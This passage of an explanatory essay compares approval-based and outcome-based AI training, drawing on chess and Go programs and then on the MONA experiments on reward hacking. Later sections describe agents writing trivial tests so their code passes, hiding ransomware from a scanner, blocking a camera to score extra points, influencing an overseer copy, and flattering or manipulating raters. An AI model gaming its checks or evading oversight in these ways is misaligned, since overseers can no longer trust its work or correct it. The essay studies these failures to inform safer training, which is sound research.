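Even so, their objections could be useful. Suppose a program makes a serious mistake on 2% of its moves, and experts object to 80% of those mistakes but also to 10% of its good moves. Only 14% of their objections would be correct. If the experts could veto moves, they would reject about six good moves for every bad one. But if the program only rechecked the moves they questioned, it would recheck about 11% of its moves and have a chance to correct 80% of its mistakes.

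People can find larger gaps in a program's judgement too. *Human games* records that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and AI researcher, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the KGS Go server, which was based on KataGo. Pelrine led the program to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and the program didn't respond to the danger in time. The trick worked even when Pelrine gave the program a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a top human would almost never lose.

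Pelrine learned to exploit the weakness from the games of another program, which researchers had trained to beat KataGo. But once people know about the trap, they can see it forming on the board and mark down the moves that lead into it.

KataGo's training has also drawn on human knowledge of difficult positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* identifies unusual shapes as a blind spot of modern Go programs and describes training KataGo on a famously hard problem that involves them. KataGo played training games from positions in the problem and learned from the results, without being given the moves that people believed were best.

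## Can search or a better rater raise the ceiling?

Both search and a better rater can raise the ceiling considerably. A network that learned chess from Stockfish's ratings of single moves reached grandmaster level in fast online games, although it stayed well below Stockfish. A small amount of search improved a program trained on human games by almost 400 Elo points against strong players. Advice from stronger players might also improve weak raters, but the experiments are too small to show by how much.

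### A network with Stockfish as its rater

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained what amounts to an approval-based agent with an engine in place of the human. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds per move estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion move ratings across about 530 million positions, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

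Networks with up to 270 million parameters then learned to predict the ratings and played the move with the highest predicted rating. They didn't search, and their training never used game results.

The largest network earned a rating of 2895 playing blitz (games of a few minutes) against people on Lichess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that the median grandmaster has a blitz rating of 2730 there. Memorisation can't explain the network's level, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

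A tournament between programs separates the limit set by the rater from the losses in learning. These ratings are comparable only with each other.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
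| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The fourth player is the rater, which always plays the move it rates highest. An agent that predicted the ratings perfectly would therefore also play at 2711. The largest network plays 412 points below that, so it should score about 9% against the rater.

Stockfish loses another 224 points by rating moves one at a time. Both versions spend roughly 1.5 seconds on a typical position, which has about 30 legal moves. The rater divides that time equally among the moves, while the stronger version can spend more of it on the promising ones.

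The network's rating of 2895 against people may overstate its strength, since it reached only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, and that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable.

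### Why the network falls short of its rater

Bigger networks came closer to Stockfish's strength, but slowly. Between 9 million and 136 million parameters, each doubling added about 60 points, and the last doubling added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, the network would have to be about a thousand times larger to match its rater. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that size alone will close the gap.

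Better designs would probably help. One of Leela's networks, also playing without search, scored 2418 in the same tournament. *Stop Regressing* (2024) trained networks on the same Stockfish ratings and found that a different way of scoring their predictions was enough for them to solve puzzles as well as AlphaZero with search. Ruoss and colleagues adopted that method, and their largest network solved 95.4% of puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with search, but was still 171 points weaker in the tournament. This may be because a puzzle always contains something to find, while an ordinary game can be decided by a quiet move that nobody would set as a puzzle.

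Ruoss and colleagues also compared training on ratings with training on demonstrations. A small network that learned the ratings of all legal moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. Most of that advantage seems to come from the number of examples, since rating every move gives about 30 examples per position. The difference largely disappeared when both kinds of network were trained on the same number of examples. Stockfish can supply ratings almost for free, but a developer who pays people by the hour might do as well asking them for the best move in many positions as asking them to rate every move in a few.

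The rating scale caused one weakness. When Stockfish saw a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate would take. In one game the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, because it rated both moves equally. On the next turn it might switch to another winning plan, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won easily. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all had ratings above 99%. A human rater could avoid the problem by giving faster wins slightly higher ratings.

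The experiment shows that training on single moves can produce very strong play if the ratings are good and plentiful. Human raters couldn't supply nearly as many ratings.

### Language models trained on engine ratings

Language models have learned much less from the same kind of rating. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model wrote out its reasoning about a position and then named a move, several times per position. Training made the answers with above-average ratings more likely. The rater was the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues' experiment.

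Graded ratings usually worked better than giving 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for everything else. The all-or-nothing scheme failed completely for two of the three models, probably because a model that never finds the solution gets the same score for every attempt and has nothing to learn from. But even with graded ratings, all the models levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for a program rated about 1800.

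Hwang and colleagues tested whether the models lacked reasoning skill by first training two of them on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3. The two models then wrote longer and more careful analyses but solved no more puzzles. Without chess training, none of the models could correctly write out the position after one to five given moves, and the best of them picked the better of two moves 53.7% of the time. Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models lacked basic chess knowledge and that training on ratings mainly strengthens abilities a model already has.

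That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in Ruoss and colleagues' experiment started with no chess knowledge and learned only from ratings. But they were trained on about 28,000 times as many positions, with a rating for every legal move in each, while the language models received ratings only for the moves they suggested. So the plateau may be due more to the small amount of chess in the models' training than to a limit on what can be learned from ratings.

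*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports the same plateau in the quality of another language model's moves, although training made illegal moves rarer and ended false claims of checkmate. *ChessArena* (2025), which also trained a small model with graded rewards, suggests that learning only the few best moves is effective in chess. If so, much of the detail in a full set of ratings is wasted on moves no sensible player would consider.

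In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues got much further by supplying the missing knowledge directly. Their program, QUEEN, connects a small language model to one of Leela's networks. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check after a given sequence of moves. They then trained the model to imitate 15,000 explanations of chess positions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. After this training, the program was rated 1782 on the Lichess scale. Versions without the Leela network or without the board questions lost every game.

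QUEEN then improved through seven rounds of analysis and training. In each round, it picked three promising moves in each of about 400,000 positions and analysed where they led. A second language model merged these analyses into one explanation of the original position. QUEEN trained only on the explanations whose recommended move Stockfish rated at least as highly as the move from QUEEN's first attempt. Its rating rose to 2697.

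The same test rated Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071, so general-purpose language models can now beat most club players but not grandmasters. Newer models may well be stronger. Each rating is based on only 32 games and could easily be off by 60 points. QUEEN contains a very strong chess network, so its strength doesn't show that a language model can learn good chess from ratings alone. In positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time, which suggests that it isn't simply copying Leela.

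### How AlphaGo Zero became its own teacher

A rater doesn't have to be strong at the start if it can improve along with the agent. AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, had no outside rater at all. Its network gives two outputs for each position: a probability p for every move, and a forecast v of the result. A search of 1,600 simulated continuations uses both outputs and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the winner. According to Silver and colleagues, training then makes

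l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

as small as possible. Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and π_a is the probability of move a after the search, based on how often the search tried it. The first term pulls the forecast towards the real result. The second is the penalty that imitation engines use, except that the network copies the search and not a human. The third keeps the network's weights θ small.

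Suppose a chess program trained like this gives Nxd5 a probability of 70% in the Two Knights position and Na5 25%. The search follows Nxd5 for a few moves, finds the knight sacrifice, and spends most of its remaining simulations on Na5. The resulting probabilities are 20% for Nxd5 and 75% for Na5. After training on them, the network gives Na5 the higher probability even without search, so the next search can start with Na5 and look further ahead.

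The theorem about approval-based agents guarantees one step of improvement on the rater's play. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero's search as a multi-step improvement, which the program repeats from a better starting point each time. In the earlier example with moves A, B and C, repeating this process could eventually lead the program to C, the strongest move.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presents the same idea under the name Expert Iteration and applies it to the board game Hex. It compares search to slow, deliberate thought and the network to intuition, which improves with repeated study.

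After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Search still added more than 2,100 Elo points to the final network's rating. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in chess AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero more than made up for the difference by choosing better which moves to examine.

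A program that starts with human examples can improve in the same way. AlphaGo Master used human games as well as AlphaGo Zero's training method, and beat leading professionals 60–0 online, so the human examples didn't limit it to human level. They gave it no lasting advantage, though, as it later lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

### A loop built on judgement

The day after DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, Christiano compared it with his own plans in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. He proposes replacing the game search with another way of turning many quick judgements into a better one. For example, a system that answers questions could split a hard question into parts, answer each part and combine the answers. It would then learn to give the combined answer directly, which would make it better at answering the parts next time.

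His essay on approval-based agents already described a version of this plan in which simple agents start with simple overseers and both become stronger together. In chess, Hugh might begin as a 1600-strength player rating moves alone. Arthur learns from those ratings. Hugh then rates new moves with help from several copies of Arthur, asking one for the opponent's best reply and another to judge the position after it. These ratings should be better than his first ones, so they can train a stronger Arthur, who gives better help in the next round. For the plan to work, Hugh has to recognise which changes are improvements.

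A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that Go differs from his scheme because somebody eventually wins, which stops the program's judgements from drifting too far from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense than his scheme in general, and more likely to be stable. The correction happens during training, which adjusts the program's forecasts to fit the real winner of each game. The search usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on those forecasts.

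Looking ahead corrects some errors of judgement without using the results of actual games. If Hugh overlooks that a piece is under attack, he will notice when the analysis reaches the position where it is captured. But if he rates every position with an extra bishop 5 percentage points too high, looking ten moves ahead won't help if the bishop is still on the board. He will make the same error there, and Arthur will learn it. AlphaGo Zero's method would correct this error as game results came in.

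Chess offers a judgement loop some protection against error, since everybody recognises checkmate. Ratings one move before checkmate should therefore be reliable, and they could help correct ratings two moves before it, then three. But this correction would take many rounds to reach the middle of the game, and each round could introduce new errors.

QUEEN's training comes close to testing such a loop. Its analyses of later positions improved its explanation of the current one, and it gained 915 Elo points over seven rounds. But Stockfish rejected bad analyses in every round and supplied a good move when all three of QUEEN's suggestions were mistakes. Without that help, QUEEN might have stopped improving much earlier, or become better at justifying its own errors.

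### Adding search to programs trained on people

An agent can also search without being retrained. In the example with A, B and C, an agent that looked one move further could replace the rater's low rating of C with his rating of the follow-up he would have missed. If he recognised how strong the follow-up was, the agent would play C.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, added this kind of search to Allie, a program trained on 91 million blitz games from Lichess to predict people's moves, how long they would think and who would win. The search averages only 50 simulations per move. One version runs the same number on every move, and another runs more when Allie predicts that a person would think for longer.

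Allie and the older Maia networks played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Most versions tried to match the strength of each opponent. The table gives each program's estimated rating against players rated about 2500, and the average difference between its strength and its opponents' across all levels.

| Program | Rating against 2500-rated players | Average difference from opponents |
|---|---|---|
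| Maia | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie, choosing moves as often as people do | 2136 | 127 |
| Allie, always playing the most probable move of a 2500-rated player | 2260 | 328 |
| Allie with the same amount of search on every move | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with more search on difficult moves | 2528 | 49 |

Search improved Allie by 392 points against these opponents, and more than half of the improvement came from using the search where people would stop to think. If the games were spread evenly, each rating in the middle column would be based on fewer than 200 games, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Allie's moves were as human as before, with the search versions matching people's moves 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.7% without search. Players still complained about blunders late in the game.

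Allie learned only from human games, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but it also learned who won them, so its forecasts come from results rather than anyone's approval. To test approval, researchers could replace those forecasts with predictions of how people would rate each position. The closest existing evidence is the version of Crafty that used search with weights derived from annotators' verdicts. It played about as well as the hand-tuned original.

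Earlier, the developers of Maia had found that even a little search made its predictions of human moves worse. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that this depends on how much weight the search gets. Their search looks for a policy π that makes

Σ_a Q(s, a) π(a) − λ D_KL(τ ‖ π)

as large as possible. The first term is the expected result. In the second, τ is the policy learned from people, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from it. With a large λ the program plays almost as people do, and with a small one it plays whatever the search likes best.

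With 50 simulations per move and a suitable λ, the program predicted people's moves slightly better than the same network without search:

| Network | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go network, trained on professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

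When search had too much weight, accuracy for players rated 1100 fell to 47.4%. Search helped more in predicting stronger players' moves, which agrees with Carlson's later finding that engine analysis helps to predict elite players' moves but helps little with other players' moves.

The gains in strength were much larger. At some settings the searching program won more than 90% of its games against the plain network, a gap of about 380 Elo points, and still predicted people's moves better. The comparison favours search, though, because the plain network chose its moves at random according to their probabilities, which is a weak way to play. Jacob and colleagues extended the method to Diplomacy, a board game in which everyone moves at once, and again produced a stronger program that predicted people's moves as well as imitation did.

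Maia's developers said that every version was stronger than the players it learned from, but Jacob and colleagues concluded from the bots' Lichess ratings that the strongest version was clearly weaker than those players, except in the very fastest games. This makes sense if players rated 1900 calculate more than those rated 1100.

Both experiments used short searches, and neither produced a superhuman player. A longer search might add more strength, but it would also be more likely to reach a position that the network badly overrates. A short search would not have found Move 37 if the move's value really lay in a fight a hundred moves later.

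### Weak players with strong advisers

Advisers could improve the rater instead of the agent. A player weaker than his advisers can still add something if he chooses between them better than chance. Suppose two programs disagree in 30% of positions, and the first is right in half of those and the second in the other half. Someone who picks the right program 60% of the time when they disagree raises his share of correct choices across all positions by 3 percentage points, compared with always following the same program.

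Something like this happened in freestyle chess, where people may consult any program. *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes research by Ken Regan that found teams of people and computers made better moves. This was partly because the human could choose between the programs when they disagreed. Engines have improved so much since then that the human may no longer contribute anything.

Those programs made mistakes but weren't designed to mislead anyone. In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reports a game that tests a harder problem, in which some advisers lie. The experiment calls for an opponent stronger than the player and advisers stronger than the opponent. A weak player faced the program Komodo 12 with three advisers, one honest and two trying to make him lose. He knew that some were lying but not which.

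Deception removes much of the advantage of choosing between advisers. Honest programs disagree wherever their analysis differs, and the player can easily settle some of those disagreements. A dishonest adviser can recommend good moves most of the time and save the bad one for a position too complicated for the player to judge. When two of three advisers are dishonest, a vote would make matters worse. The player has to make the advisers show him concrete moves and replies, then check them himself.

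Lying well is also hard. One of the dishonest advisers recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately criticised. The second dishonest adviser might have criticised it to gain the player's trust, or because it was too obviously bad to defend.

One game can't show whether the advice helped. If honest and dishonest advisers together raised a player's chance of winning from 10% to 30%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 60 games with advisers and 60 without. A player can also see how earlier suggestions turned out over a whole game, which a rater judging a single move can't do.

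Readers of the report proposed a quicker test, in which the player chooses a move in one position where strong players agree on the best move but weak players can't identify it. Another suggestion was to let a player question two engines and guess which is stronger. Varying the engines' strength would show whether people can still tell a 2700-rated engine from a 3300-rated one when both are far above their own level.

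## What do games imply for approval-based agents elsewhere?

Outside games, an approval-based agent would probably miss some excellent plans because its raters wouldn't see the point of them, which is also why it would have missed Move 37. But outcome training also works less well there. Winning is the whole aim of Go, so a strange plan that wins is a good plan. If a company rewards an agent for profit or for passing tests, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the scoring.

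### Why train an agent one step at a time?

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues developed a training method, MONA, to prevent hacks that take several steps and go unnoticed. Each step may look harmless, because the hack works only when the agent combines them.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice bad behaviour. This doesn't correct behaviour they miss, and penalties can teach an agent to hide what it does. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by emailing ransomware until a scanner catches the malicious code. If training penalises the agent whenever the scanner catches it, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

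Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so compressing the code gets credit for the money that arrives later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Compressing the code therefore gets no extra credit unless the overseer thinks it is useful, even if the overseer never considered how compression could defeat a scanner. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only the overseer's approval encourages it to prepare for later steps.

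This removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent might still hack because of habits it had before training, or stumble on a hack whose every step looks good. MONA also does nothing to prevent a single action that fools the overseer.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. It then wrote a program and earned a reward based on the share of those tests the program passed. A second copy of the model scored the tests only for correctness, not for how much of the problem they covered. This score counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

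Suppose the agent can write either varied or trivial tests, and both would score 0.9 for correctness. Its program would pass 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training compares the totals:

varied tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.70 = 0.79

trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.00 = 1.09

Trivial tests win. MONA credits the tests with 0.09 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial ones.

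The agents behaved much like this. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list with Python's built-in function. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA agents earned less measured reward on average but did better on thorough hidden tests. Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

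MONA didn't teach the agent to write varied tests, since the scores didn't depend on variety. It left the model's existing tendencies unchanged, so a model that started out writing unvaried tests might well have continued to. The agent could also have cheated in a single step by writing a program that listed the expected answers, but a small penalty for long programs discouraged this.

The experiment can't show whether an agent can become a better programmer than its rater. The agent and the rater were the same model, but the researchers told only the agent to act like a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. Training may therefore have just recovered skill the model already had. In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary training led an agent to use information it was supposed to ignore, but MONA didn't.

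### How far ahead should the agent look?

The third experiment uses a small grid on which an agent pushes two boxes toward a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent earns a point for each box. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole for two points.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated how valuable each action would be to an agent that behaved as intended, and used these values as approval, sometimes with random errors added. They varied the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards and approval count towards an action. MONA uses a horizon of one.

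With accurate approval, a horizon of one produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons increasingly led the agent to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. A longer horizon probably helps because it lets the agent consider the real point for the first box, which can outweigh errors in the ratings. If the horizon is too long, the agent also learns to get the second point by blocking the camera.

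When blocking the camera required more boxes, the hack took more steps, so a longer horizon was safe. A developer with a real task wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and would have to choose the horizon cautiously. Chess programs don't face this problem because the most distant reward is the result of the game, which is what the designers want.

Very bad approval can do more harm than none. An agent without approval hacked less than one with very noisy approval, although it needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. Good approval could also correct bad behavior. When training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA removed this behavior about as quickly as it trained a new agent.

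### Rewarding steps isn't enough

Some language model developers already use process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's work as well as the final result. The test-writing experiment shows that this can fail to prevent multi-step hacking. Both agents received the same reward for each step, and they differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards writing the tests. When later rewards count towards earlier steps, training favours steps that both look good and set up a high score.

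Step rewards are therefore compatible with outcome training, so a developer who wants the protection of approval must also prevent later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. This is the clearest result so far on step and outcome rewards for language-model agents, but each task had only two steps. Shah later said the team had tried more realistic tasks but found it hard to get multi-step training of language models to work at all, with or without MONA.

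*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, accepts that training without long-term outcomes lowers performance. It suggests that overseers might still give good approval feedback, even to superhuman systems. It also says that, with the notable exception of MONA, nobody has tested related methods in frontier AI systems. However, the MONA test used a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than today's best.

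For longer tasks, the evidence still comes from the grid with the camera. In published results that Heath analysed, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with exact approval produced none. Heath's own agents, which used learned approval, never hacked in the best run, but they also rarely completed the task as intended, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so hacking might still appear with more training.

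### Six ways to decide what to approve

An overseer can judge an action before anything happens, wait for the final result, or do something in between. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods, ordered roughly from safest to least safe, with later methods generally allowing higher measured performance.

| How the overseer rates an action | Equivalent in chess | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asks "would this help me finish the task?" | Rates a move as if she had to play on herself | Excludes plans she couldn't carry out |
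| Predicts how useful it is if the agent carries on | Rates a move as if the agent will play on | Excludes plans whose value she can't see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster | Consults a grandmaster or an engine | She may reward a hack without understanding it |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or for real | Plays out the game | The agent may steer her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Lets the agent play a practice game | Most of the protection disappears |
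| Lets the agent finish for real | Uses the result of the game | No protection beyond ordinary outcome training |

With the second method, the rater in the earlier example could approve move C if he knew the agent would find the follow-up, even though he would miss it himself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't devise or carry out. Their main experiments with language models used this kind of approval.

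They also tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the task, which is close to the fourth method. Multi-step hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the copy's decision. So the overseer must judge whether a plan looks good without checking how it turns out.

In chess, using a method further down the table does not reduce safety. The network that learned from Stockfish's ratings used the third method, and AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. Both played far better than a program that relies on human approval is likely to play. For tasks with less reliable outcomes, nobody has measured how much each method increases capability or reduces safety.

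### Is the lost capability worth it?

Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would struggle to find Move 37 and might never do so, since people hadn't expected a program to show such foresight. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacks. They think it could become necessary when outcome measures are unreliable and people can no longer judge what an agent does along the way.

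Christiano was more optimistic. He expected approval to provide the benefits of pursuing goals in most situations, while being easier to specify and more robust to error. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that the drawbacks would be large and the safety benefit doubtful. If DeepMind had needed to understand the advantages of each of AlphaGo's moves before training it to play them, he wrote, the program would have arrived years or decades later.

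The same problem arises with everyday tasks. Suppose an agent sends an email whose value won't be clear until the reply comes. In approval-based training, the overseer must judge the email before then. In ordinary training, she can wait to reward the agent until a good reply arrives and leave the training algorithm to credit the email.

Ngo also showed that any set of approval ratings has an equivalent in ordinary training. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows, the equivalent reward is

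R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_a′ M(s′, a′),

where γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 and nothing to gain after the task ends, the total reward is

M(s₀, a₀) − Σ_t≥1 [max_a M(s_t, a) − M(s_t, a_t)].

Each bracket measures how far a later action falls short of the highest approval available. The total is largest when every bracket is zero and the first action also has the highest approval, so an agent that maximises the total always takes the top-rated action, exactly as an approval-based agent does. Any safety benefit from approval must therefore come from the ratings people give or the errors they make.

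In reply, Shah agreed that perfect approval and perfect rewards would work equally well, but he thought that small errors in a reward can encourage disastrous behaviour, which small errors in approval rarely do. His example was a program that learned to drive a boat in circles during a race because circling scored points. A person rating each manoeuvre wouldn't have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that an attentive supervisor could also notice the circling and penalise it in ordinary training.

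The test-writing experiment partly supports Shah. Neither agent's rewards measured how thorough its tests were, but this omission did much more damage when later rewards were credited to earlier actions. The result doesn't contradict Ngo's formula, which would require the researchers to change the rewards. But it suggests that the flawed rewards developers are likely to have would do less harm in approval-based training.

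Ngo doubted that approval would prevent manipulation either. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and works propaganda into the plot. To rate the first paragraph accurately, the supervisor has to predict how the book will continue, and a detailed enough prediction could expose her to the same propaganda. A vaguer prediction might protect her, but it might also leave her unable to tell a good opening from a bad one.

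He saw more promise in a compromise where the supervisor watches the whole task before rating each action. The bowling agent's trainers did a little of this when they waited to see where the ball was heading. Watching first makes rating easier, but an agent that misleads the supervisor at the end can earn higher ratings for all its earlier actions.

The dispute is largely about whether the overseer can remain more capable than the agent. Shah envisaged an overseer assisted by AI, so that the agent could surpass any unaided human without surpassing its overseer. He accepted that training an agent more capable than its overseer would probably require attention to consequences. Results from chess fit both positions. Stockfish's ratings can train a grandmaster-level network, but nobody has shown that assistance can enable an ordinary player to rate moves as well as Stockfish does.

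In a 2020 analysis, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considered how an agent trained on approval would compete with one that imitates people. He mentioned Deep TAMER, the method used in the bowling experiment, as one way to train the approval-trained agent. If people recognise good ideas more easily than they produce them, approval should give more useful feedback, and the agent could offer ideas that no human would have had. It could also learn to offer bad ideas that sound convincing. If those ideas take years to fail, approval would look more competitive than it is.

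Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, doubts that Christiano's scheme for strengthening agents and overseers together would work well, but thinks approval may still be useful. He compares approval to pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but he rejects the plan because he imagines how appalled Hugh would be by it now. An agent that judged plans by its overseer's present values might reject manipulation in the same way.

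Byrnes acknowledges, without claiming to have a solution, that the imagined overseer may differ from the real one and can't judge ideas the real one has never heard of. An agent inventing a new technology would soon reach concepts that mean nothing to its overseer. Byrnes's example shows that imagined approval can keep a person from deceit, which is some evidence that it could do the same for a machine, but imagining the overseer doesn't improve the overseer's judgment.

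### Where the comparison with games breaks down

**Outside games, outcomes are often mismeasured.** This lowers the real performance that outcome training can reach, but it doesn't change the limit that an overseer's judgement sets on an approval-based agent. In the test-writing experiment, the ordinary agent became better than the approval-based agent at earning its reward but worse at programming. A comparison based on chess therefore exaggerates how much performance a developer gives up by choosing approval, especially in tasks where nobody can check the result.

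Some outcomes also arrive too late to use for training. A game of Go ends within hours, but the results of a research programme or a public policy may take decades to appear. Somebody then has to predict the consequences whichever training method the developer chooses, so outcome training loses much of its advantage.

**Actions are open-ended.** A chess rater could judge all thirty moves, but an agent writing an email has practically unlimited choices. This lowers the ceiling, because a larger set of actions contains more that the overseer badly overrates. In the earlier example of 30 equally good moves, the highest rating was too high by about two standard deviations on average. With 1,000 options, the error would be about 3.2 standard deviations.

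Outside games, developers can choose what counts as one action. In chess, a rater has to judge a move before seeing the follow-up. An agent writing software could submit an odd-looking change together with the code that makes it useful, and the overseer could approve both at once. This raises the limit on how well the agent can perform. But a longer step also gives the agent more room to hide a reward hack, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, the safe step might be short.

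Many mistakes outside games are reversible. A chess player can't take back a blunder, but an agent booking a restaurant can recover from clicking the wrong link. Shah used this example to argue that occasional bad approval would make such an agent inefficient, not useless. The overseer can approve going back, and she is unlikely to repeat her mistake immediately. Rating errors therefore limit performance on such tasks less than they do in chess. This advantage disappears when an action deletes data or sends money to a stranger.

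**Raters are open to persuasion.** Unlike a chess move, which can mislead a rater only about the position, a language model's answer can also flatter her or appeal to her politics. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a deception over several steps, but the agent still benefits from making its current action look better than it is. Some chatbots, for example, agree with users' mistaken beliefs because people rate agreement highly. Persuasion raises the ratings while lowering the limit on real performance, so a developer who watches only the ratings would think the agent was improving.

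**Agents can explain themselves.** AlphaGo couldn't tell the commentators what its shoulder hit was for. An agent that can describe its plan, answer objections and show what it expects to happen could win approval for good actions that an overseer would otherwise reject. This raises the limit on how well an approval-based agent can perform, especially when the overseer can check the explanation in parts. It would help less with a plan whose value depends on a hundred later steps, because she might not be able to follow the explanation.

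Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this makes hacking within a single step more likely. Suppose an overseer rejects every unfamiliar plan when she hears no explanation, but accepts half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones when she hears one. If 10 of 100 unfamiliar plans are good, explanations lead her to accept five good plans and nine bad ones. If 50 are good, she accepts 25 good plans and five bad ones. Explanations could improve or worsen the agent's performance, depending on how many of its unfamiliar plans are good.
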